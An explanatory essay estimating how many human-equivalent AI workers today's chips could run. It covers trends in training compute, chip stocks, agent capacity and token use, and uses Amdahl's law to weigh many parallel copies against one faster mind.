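Epoch AI combined the thinking and task methods to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude. Seven million workers would be more than three times the 2.1 million at the world's largest employer, but only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, whose number Milkweed puts at roughly 1 billion.

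Epoch AI also compared its result with the brain method, which it rounded to 100,000 workers and described as around 500 times smaller. Its own numbers do not support that factor:

7 million ÷ 116,000 ≈ 60

Even 60 is too high for a fair comparison, because the 116,000 brains run around the clock while the 7 million workers put in eight hours a day. Each brain could cover three shifts, so the brain method gives about 347,000 workers, and the median of 7 million is only 20 times larger. Denain and colleagues refer to "tens of millions" of workers in their abstract, and 500 times 116,000 is 58 million, so the factor of 500 may be left over from an earlier, higher estimate. The correction matters because a factor of 20 is well within the uncertainty about the brain. If thinking took 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the brain method would also give 7 million.

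### From training chips to copies

Moravec made an older argument in 1998, based on training rather than a comparison with people. He observed that each animal has to learn individually, while a program can learn once on a big computer and its training can then be copied to any number of machines. Speech recognition programs, for example, took months or years to train, but each customer's copy came already trained.

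Modern language models make it possible to put a number on this. The compute used to train a model on D tokens could write about 3D tokens. If training lasted T seconds and each copy writes v tokens per second, the same chips can run this many copies at once:

copies = 3D ÷ (v · T)

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days and each copy writes 50 tokens per second, this gives about 77,000 copies. They would equal about 1.4 million workers by the thinking method and between 42,000 and 420,000 by the task method. The real number would be lower because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when writing than when training.

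The formula does not include the number of parameters. A larger model takes more compute both to train and to run, so enlarging the model alone does not change how many copies the training chips can run. But developers usually increase the training data as well. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* treats training compute as growing roughly with the square of the compute needed to run the model. If a developer doubles both parameters and data, training takes four times as much compute and running each copy takes twice as much, so the compute used for training could run twice as many copies. Increasing training compute 100-fold would allow ten times as many copies.

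This is how some writers arrive at enormous populations. A reader's comment under *Counting AGIs*, an online essay that looked for earlier estimates of the first population of human-level AIs, quotes one from Holden Karnofsky in 2022. Karnofsky wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would follow, for example, if training took 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

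10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 320 million copies for a year

But if training took only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the same calculation would give about 1,900 copies. The huge population therefore depends on assuming that human-level AI will need an extremely large amount of compute to train relative to the compute needed to run it.

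A developer may also want some of the chips for training. In an interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman explains that with twice as many computers, an owner can run two instances of an AI worker on different jobs, but can also use some of the computers to train a larger model. A commenter on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* cites an Epoch AI finding that developers do best to spend similar amounts on training and inference when they can trade one for the other. OpenAI's 44% for inference is consistent with this.

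Another comment on *Counting AGIs* questions whether the training cluster is the right thing to count. On this view, copies would spread to most of the world's computing capacity within months, unless the developer kept the system to itself and acted very quickly. An estimate based on one cluster would then apply only to a brief early period.

### Counts from 2026

More recent estimates cover the whole world. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week. It starts with the equivalent of 6 million H200 chips (the H200 is a successor to the H100) and assigns 60% of them to inference. It assumes that each group of eight chips produces 3,000 tokens per second, with half of that capacity reserved for busy periods. The remaining 1,500 tokens per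 second can support 15 agents, which gives a total of about 6.8 million digital employees.

Two cross-checks give similar numbers. AI companies' combined annual revenue of $90 billion would pay for 5 to 9 million such employees at the prices of leading models, and the electricity available for running language models would support about 15 million. But all three calculations use the same definition of an employee, so their agreement does not show that the definition is right.

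The chip count also reserves a share of the hardware for each employee all month, although the employee works only 160 of about 730 hours. If other employees used the chips the rest of the time, the total would be about 30 million employees. Milkweed's count for the end of 2024 has the same problem. Milkweed estimates that the world's 4 million H100-equivalents could do 8 million hours of work per hour and compares this with 1 billion knowledge workers, who work only about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Adjusting for those hours would raise the equivalent to about 34 million workers.

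Epoch AI did not convert its May 2026 estimate of global capacity into workers, but its figures make the conversion easy. It calculated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6. On Epoch AI's scale of general capability, that model is close to GPT-5, so GPT-5's token use is a reasonable stand-in. The totals depend on how much text each request contains:

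| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Workers by human thinking | Workers by tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 180 million | 5–54 million |

The same chips could equal nearly the whole human population or the workforce of a small country. The bottom row is probably the most relevant to agents on long projects, since they have to keep a lot of text available while they work. 01.me assumes 3,000 tokens per second for eight chips, which is between the rates implied by the middle and bottom rows.

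Any such count soon goes out of date, even for a fixed stock of chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reported that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 13 per year since 2023. Developers can use that gain to run more AI workers of the same quality, or about the same number of better ones.

### What "equivalent" leaves out

The 7 million workers in Epoch AI's estimate could do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do. Most jobs include some work that the model cannot do with any number of tokens, such as visiting a building site, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI could take over 7 million jobs. Most of the tokens in the estimate also already go to answering ordinary questions from ChatGPT's users, so using them all for office work would mean shutting down that service.

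A token count also doesn't measure quality. A model and a person can both complete a task, but one result may need much more checking or repair. 01.me suggests that agents may be 10 to 100 times as productive as people at writing code and documents, but no faster at operating ordinary desktop programs, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Its 6.8 million digital employees might then match 68 to 680 million people at writing code and documents. But if one agent does the work of ten people, the 6.8 million figure is a count of running agents, not human-equivalent workers.

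Figures from Meta provide a rough test of the exchange rate. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. By the thinking method, that equals four extra workers per employee, or about 340,000 in total, an increase that would be hard to miss. The task method gives about 0.125 to 1.25 extra workers per employee, which is easier to believe, although people also use tokens for experiments, duplicates and work they later discard.

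The comparison also omits what workers remember and learn. A new employee becomes more useful over months as they learn how the company works, while an instance usually starts each task with the same weights and whatever notes its operator supplies. Giving it more to remember reduces the chips' output, by a factor of 40 in Epoch AI's calculation for the Blackwell chips when the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes the computing needed for learning, so the brain method describes a more complete worker than the token methods do, but nobody knows how to build one. Epoch AI notes that AI systems could gain the advantage if they learned from their work and shared the results, since millions of instances could then pool experience that people have to acquire individually.

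## Growth in training compute, running capacity and the number of models

The estimate of 7 million AI workers was for the chips OpenAI had in fall 2025, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. By December 2025, the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though the two figures come from separate calculations. Such a count needs a date and a growth rate, and writers on AI growth may mean any of four quantities. Training compute is the computation used to produce one model. The number of distinct models depends on how many developers can afford such training and choose to do it. Running capacity is the computation that all the chips could do at once, and use is the computation that customers actually request.

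| Quantity | Recent figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 5× |
| Distinct models above 10²⁶ FLOP | about 30 projected for the start of 2027 | about 2× (projected) |
| Running capacity, in chips sold | about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 |
| Use, in tokens read and written | about 5 billion per second in spring 2026 | about 10× |

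A fivefold increase in training compute means that a single model took five times as much computation to train, and it cannot be used to predict how many copies of that model will run. Likewise, the number of tokens can grow tenfold with the same number of chips if people switch to smaller models.

### Training compute

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The estimate covers models that ranked among the five largest when they came out, and the total increase is about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times per year. Over six years, the low end would compound to a 4,100-fold increase and the high end to a 47,000-fold increase.

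Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. When a developer gives too little information for that, Epoch AI checks whether the model scores at least as well on benchmarks as models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This method becomes less reliable as developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on leading closed models released after early 2025.

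Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch AI's breakdown for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold per year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold:

1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6

This is well short of five, and the breakdown also covers a longer period, so it is a better guide to proportions than to the total. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 42% of the growth, longer runs for 32% and faster chips for 26%. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold per year, and since 2023 the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold per year. Multiplying these two rates as a check gives 5.2, which is closer to the headline figure.

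Longer runs cannot contribute forever. From 38 models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold per year, and it expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot upgrade once the run has started. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves a result proportional to

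T · e^(−gT)

The first factor rewards a longer run, while the second penalizes the older technology that an early start requires. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve 3-fold per year and hardware 1.35-fold per dollar, so

g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and T ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's median for the longest worthwhile run. The 90% intervals are wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date when runs reach it. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold per year. Developers could compensate by using more chips. They may also be able to add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that they cannot upgrade.

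### The largest run

The largest training run with a published Epoch AI estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later models have probably passed it. An estimate in the online discussion *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at around 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation assumes that each company ran 200,000 H100s, or similar hardware, for three months at 40% of their peak rate:

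4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This figure is plausible, but it rests on guesses about the size of the cluster and the length of the run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the same forum, uses the same figure for 2026 and forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, a 15-fold increase in two years, or less than 4-fold per year. Growth may already be slower than the long-term trend. If the record had grown fivefold per year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. But Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its date, and developers may have finished bigger runs without revealing them.

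A shortage of chips does not explain the gap, since OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025 could have done about 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak rate, eight times the estimate for Mythos. The company used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than to final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that such experiments let developers find out which training recipes work before they commit to an expensive run. It also notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. The size of the largest run is therefore an imperfect measure of progress and of how much a company spends on research.

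### Comparison with a human upbringing

A person also needs years of learning before they can do skilled work. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the equivalent for the first 30 years of life is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs during an upbringing. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ratio could be from 5 to 50,000. The largest training runs therefore use more computation than a growing child's brain throughout that range, which counts against the idea that AI systems lack some human abilities only because they have had less computation.

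The ratio doesn't mean that Grok 4 learned 500 times as much as a person. Evolution had already shaped the brain's structure before birth, and the comparison doesn't count that. People and models also learn from different material. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens processes about 7.5 trillion words, while someone who read for 16 hours a day for 30 years at the average adult speed would read only 2.5 billion. People evidently need far less text, but they also see, touch and move things, and test their guesses by acting on them. The brain's estimated computing rate includes all of this.

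The 500 lifetimes' worth of arithmetic takes months because many thousands of chips work on it in parallel, not one lifetime after another. The serial part of training is a sequence of updates to the weights, each combining the chips' results from a large batch of text.

The comparison also depends on how many instances share the result of training. Grok 4's training comes to about one human upbringing per instance when divided among 500 instances, and about a two-thousandth of an upbringing when divided among a million.

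### Distinct models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than a given amount of compute. Notable models include those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from the money invested in its hardware, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then placed other models below this maximum in roughly the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, when a few models came close to the largest and many used far less compute. Finally, it drew as many models from this distribution as it expected developers to release that year and counted those above the threshold.

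The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, from February 2025. The median projection was about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Two other scenarios varied the investment, the total number of models and the number that come close to the largest:

| Scenario | Cost of hardware for the largest run, 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
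|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP grows quickly because that threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs keep getting bigger. In the median scenario, the number of notable models released each year grows by only 18% annually, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run grows by 11%. But the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about 2,000-fold over five years, so a level of compute that only one company had reached in early 2025 becomes ordinary. The number of models above the threshold can therefore grow quickly even if the number of developers at the frontier stays nearly constant.

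The number of models above earlier compute thresholds grew in a similar way. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. By May 2025, at least 324 had probably passed that level. Projections for individual years have been less exact. The same page projected that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if training compute grew fourfold per year, and Grok 3 passed it a few weeks after the year ended.

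At the end of 2026, it is hard to tell whether the projection of 30 models was right, because developers have not disclosed enough information. A lack of hardware would not have prevented them from reaching that number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives one H100-equivalent a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about double the H100's rate in the 16-bit format. At 40% of that peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.5 million chip-days. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, had 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the smallest stock of the five leading developers, and could in principle complete such a run in two and a half days. The number of models above the threshold now depends mostly on what developers choose to train.

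Other ways of counting models give very different totals. Epoch AI's projection counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each released variant as a separate model would count two. The projection also leaves out unannounced models, such as those developers use only internally, and many smaller public models that are not notable. Of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, only 156 met the criteria for notability. Data on notable models can also be incomplete, and Epoch AI had training compute for only 44 of the 70 new ones it counted in 2023.

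Totals from public repositories, the websites where developers share model files, include compressed copies and slightly retrained versions of existing models. Anyone can upload these, so one original training run may lead to thousands of entries. Download totals are an even less accurate measure of the number of models, since an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts a new server. The leading closed models do not appear in repositories, although each may run as millions of instances. Epoch AI's database, which also includes small and historical systems, has more than 3,700 entries.

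The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. If lawmakers leave such a threshold unchanged, regulators will have to supervise more models every year, including many far behind the most capable ones.

### The stock of chips

Running capacity depends on how many chips exist and how powerful they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

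That total comes from company revenues, prices, press reports and analysts' estimates. The 90% interval for each chip typically spans a factor of two. The estimates are best for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its sales, and weakest for Amazon. They cover chips delivered rather than chips in use, and don't subtract retired ones. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Stanford University's AI Index gives 17.1 million for early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the Index has the same growth rate and Nvidia share as Epoch AI.

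Published growth rates for the stock differ because they cover different periods. Epoch AI gives about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. The stock tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6-fold in 2023. When sales grow this fast, recent purchases make up most of the stock, so its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. The decline from 3.3 to 2.6 is therefore expected after the 2023 surge, even if sales keep growing at their current pace.

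If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of those were new. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026, for a rough total of 53 million by the end of the year. Longer forecasts are very sensitive to the starting point. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, start from about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, assume a doubling every nine months and arrive at 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents was for the end of 2025, and the same growth rate from that date would give 320 million by the end of 2028.

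The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In November 2026, the 96 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. That is less than a third of the projected stock, so much of the world's capacity is either in smaller sites or not yet installed.

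The stock also has many owners and uses. Epoch AI estimated how much of it the five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
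| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 40% to 50% of those then running. Much of the rest runs other companies' language models, or systems that recommend videos and advertisements. An estimate of the AI workforce that assigns all the world's chips to leading models therefore assumes that the chips' owners would stop using them for anything else.

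### Capacity for agents

Peak arithmetic speed understates how much more agent work the newest chips can do. A headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, dated November 18, 2026, reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, the comparison is between all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The 90% interval for growth in agent capacity is 4.2- to 5.1-fold.

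Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve simultaneously. In the standard request, the model already has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones. For a model like Kimi K2.6, a cache that long takes up roughly 9 gigabytes per user, so memory limits the chips more than arithmetic does. The index therefore also accounts for memory size and speed, the connections between chips, and support for more compact number formats.

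Newer chips improved more in these respects than in peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calculates that one Nvidia GB300 can handle eight times as much agent work as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in 8-bit FLOP/s. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied 73% of the world's agent capacity but 50% of its peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips. As Blackwell chips became a larger part of the stock, agent capacity grew faster than FLOP/s.

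The index is a calculation that leaves out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it against real runs of the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. This error would not affect the growth rate if it lowered every chip's output by the same proportion, but older chips may have more mature software and come closer to their predicted output. In that case, actual growth was slower than 4.6-fold.

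Tests on real agent sessions can show even larger differences. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve while meeting targets for writing speed and for the wait before the first token. Nvidia reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference, or about 24-fold for the same amount of electricity. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good, and the results come from one speed target. A strict target can make an older chip look especially weak, because agents served slightly too slowly don't count.

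Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The change of chip generation also brought an unusually large gain. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplies agent capacity per chip by eight, but moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should multiply it by only about 2.2.

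### Tokens and running agents

Use of AI models has grown faster than any measure of hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Google alone reported 1.2 billion per second. Both totals had been growing about tenfold per year. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce grows only 3.4-fold per year if the model and request length stay the same.

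These rates are compatible because the models in use have changed. Developers can meet more requests by using smaller, more efficient models and by putting idle chips to work. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that this estimate tracks the price of answering one question with models that scored at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. As that cost falls, people find more uses for AI, and the number of tokens can rise much faster than the amount of computing used to process them.

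Token totals are also harder to interpret than chip counts, because they usually combine the tokens models read with those they write, and count a token from a tiny model the same as one from the largest. Epoch AI compares the worldwide total of 5 billion tokens per second directly with its estimates of how many tokens the Blackwell chips could write. But if eight tokens in nine are input, the ratio it assumes for Google, the models were writing only about 560 million tokens per second, under 3% of the 20 billion that Epoch AI calculates for short requests. Even if demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to reach capacity.

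Demand could exceed supply much sooner for agents, whose long inputs reduce the same chips' output to 500 million tokens per second. Epoch AI considered a case in which every software developer who uses AI daily, about 47% of 30 million developers, used as much as the heaviest corporate users. If they used AI at the rate of Meta's employees, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. If each spent $300 per day, the reported limit for some Apple engineers, they could buy up to 4 billion per second at prices like Kimi K2.6's. Few developers use that much, so this is potential demand. But there were already signs of shortage in May 2026. Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, and the price of renting chips had risen about 30% that year.

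Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of running agents. The token totals allow a rough estimate of all instances, including ordinary chatbots. If each instance writes 50 tokens per second, 560 million output tokens per second correspond to about 11 million instances writing at any moment. If requests contain 25 input tokens for every output token, which is closer to the pattern for coding agents, the number falls to about 4 million. Both figures leave out agents waiting for a tool or a person. Multiplying Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip by the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 gives 86 million, but that is the number of agents those chips could serve on one benchmark, not the number that were running.

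### Human numbers and the limits on growth

The world's population grows by a little under 1% per year and at that rate doubles in around 80 years. A child needs about two decades to become a worker. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the world's population grew by less than 2%. If a stock of chips equal to 7 million workers grew 3.4-fold per year, it would match the world's 1 billion knowledge workers in about four years.

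That calculation assumes that operators use all the new capacity to run more instances, rather than larger models or longer reasoning. Unlike a human population, an AI population can grow by a million almost at once if an operator has idle chips. Once those chips are in use, it can grow only as fast as companies make chips and build data centers to house them. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

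The supply of AI chips is vulnerable because a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI also found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Chipmakers can no longer expand much by taking memory and packaging from other industries, so further growth requires new factories.

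Electricity is another constraint. AI data centers could draw about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Heffernan cites research finding that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers grows about 1.34-fold per year. If the total computing capacity of AI chips grows 2.5-fold per year, their power use would grow about 1.9-fold per year, bringing the total to more than 100 gigawatts by late 2027.

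Money may limit growth first. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% per year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Together these increase the computing power they can buy 2.5-fold per year, which matches the growth in chip sales. Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion per year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, buyers would have to increase their spending 2.7-fold every year to expand the computing power they buy fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend more than $7 trillion in 2029.

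Leading developers have avoided this limit so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's trends page suggests that the growth in training compute will continue through 2030, but in its May analysis Epoch AI expects a slowdown within a few years unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. A slowdown is more consistent with current rates of spending. The stock would still grow, since even constant spending adds chips every year and each generation of chips does more per dollar.

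## When many copies can replace a faster mind

An operator with more chips can run more copies of a model or, within limits, run each copy faster. A million copies at human speed do as much thinking per day as one mind at a million times human speed. The fast mind can do anything the copies can by taking their tasks one after another, provided it has all their skills and enough memory. But the copies can match the fast mind only if the job splits into a million parts that can all start at once and combining the results takes almost no time.

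### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. Suppose n workers can share a fraction p of a job equally, while the rest has to happen in sequence. If one worker needs one unit of time for the whole job, n workers need 1 − p for the sequential part and p/n for the shared part, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Take a job of 100 hours, of which 95 are divisible:

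| Copies | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

If five hours of a 100-hour job must be done in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster. If only half of the job can be divided, the limit is twice as fast. A million copies can finish a job 500,000 times faster only if no more than about a millionth of it is sequential, which is about seven seconds of a 2,000-hour working year. These limits leave out the time workers spend explaining things to one another, so real teams usually do worse.

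Copies can sometimes start later steps before earlier ones finish by guessing the earlier results, as in speculative decoding. If a step has two possible results, two copies can start on the next step, one for each result. At two results per step, a million copies could work on every branch of a 19-step sequence at once, but at ten results per step they could cover only six steps. Guessing is an inefficient substitute for speed because each further step multiplies the number of copies needed.

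Amdahl's law describes a problem of fixed size, as *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) points out. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, contrasts it with John Gustafson's 1988 argument that extra processors are useful for doing more work in the same time. In the original 100 hours, a million copies could do a million times as much of the divisible work, so for a long queue of separate jobs they are nearly as good as a mind a million times faster.

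### Thinking and waiting

The sequential part of a job can include both thinking and waiting. A faster mind gets through the thinking sooner, but it still has to wait for an experiment to finish, a chip to arrive or a person to reply. Let d be the share of the job that is divisible thinking, s the share that is sequential thinking and w the share that is waiting. If n copies each think k times as fast as a person, then

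speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + s/k + d/(n·k))

Suppose that the 100-hour job consists of 80 hours of divisible thinking, 15 hours of sequential thinking and 5 hours of waiting:

| Workers | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A million copies at human speed | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| One copy at 10 times human speed | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| A thousand copies at 10 times human speed | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| One mind at a million times human speed | 5.0 | 20.0 |

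In this example, one copy at ten times human speed beats a million copies at human speed. A thousand copies at that speed already provide close to the maximum gain, so a much faster mind would save only another hour and a half.

A laboratory can shorten some of the waiting by buying enough equipment to run 20 independent tests side by side, and more copies could help plan the tests and analyze the results. But each test still takes just as long, and extra equipment doesn't help if each test depends on the result of the one before.

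### The price of speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers how people would choose between speed and number if both were for sale. He imagines an economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains, and estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, for speeds from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. This is plausible because, as Good noted, one fast component can do the work of many neurons. An owner who wants a faster em can add circuits so that each simulates fewer neurons.

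If computing were the only cost, one em at 1,000 times human speed would cost the same as 1,000 ems at human speed. But each em also needs memory. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson reasons that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. If computing at human speed costs c and memory costs m, the totals are

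1,000 ems at human speed: 1,000c + 1,000m

1 em at 1,000 times human speed: 1,000c + m

The fast em is cheaper and can handle sequential work, but Hanson expects most ems to run well below the maximum speed. Near that maximum, each further gain costs more than the one before. An em that controls a body only needs to react as fast as the body can move, and one that spends the day talking with people gains little by thinking much faster than they do. Fast ems also notice delays when they talk over long distances. An em that does two jobs may be less suited to each and lose time switching. Hanson expects owners to pay for speed mainly in races against competitors and in work that needs close coordination, such as managing a company or writing a large, intricate program.

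Costs scale differently for language models. Instances that share a chip also share the model's weights, so another instance needs only its own cache. Extra speed, however, quickly becomes expensive. In Epoch AI's example, reducing the number of users on a rack from 10,000 to 100 gives each user text 3.4 times as fast but cuts the rack's total output by a factor of 29. Under Hanson's proportional costs, total output would stay the same.

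Using several copies can also cost customers less than using a faster one. Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles the price per token for up to 2.5 times the speed. If three quarters of a job can be divided, five ordinary instances could finish it as soon as one fast instance for half the price, as long as they wrote no extra tokens. If less than 60% can be divided, no number of ordinary instances can match the fast one. Customers can buy thousands of additional instances of the leading models, but not much more speed than fast mode provides.

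### Forecasts that multiply speed by number

Forecasters often multiply speed by number to get a single total. Jacob Steinhardt's essay on a possible model of 2030 assumes that each copy works five times as fast as a person and that the developer can run about 1.8 million copies:

1.8 million copies × 5 × 0.2 years = 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months

Because the copies never stop working, it would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours to do as much in the same time. The multiplication gives the right total only if the jobs are separate, so that no copy has to wait for another. In 2.4 months at five times human speed, a single chain of thought can cover at most one year of human thinking, however many copies contribute to it.

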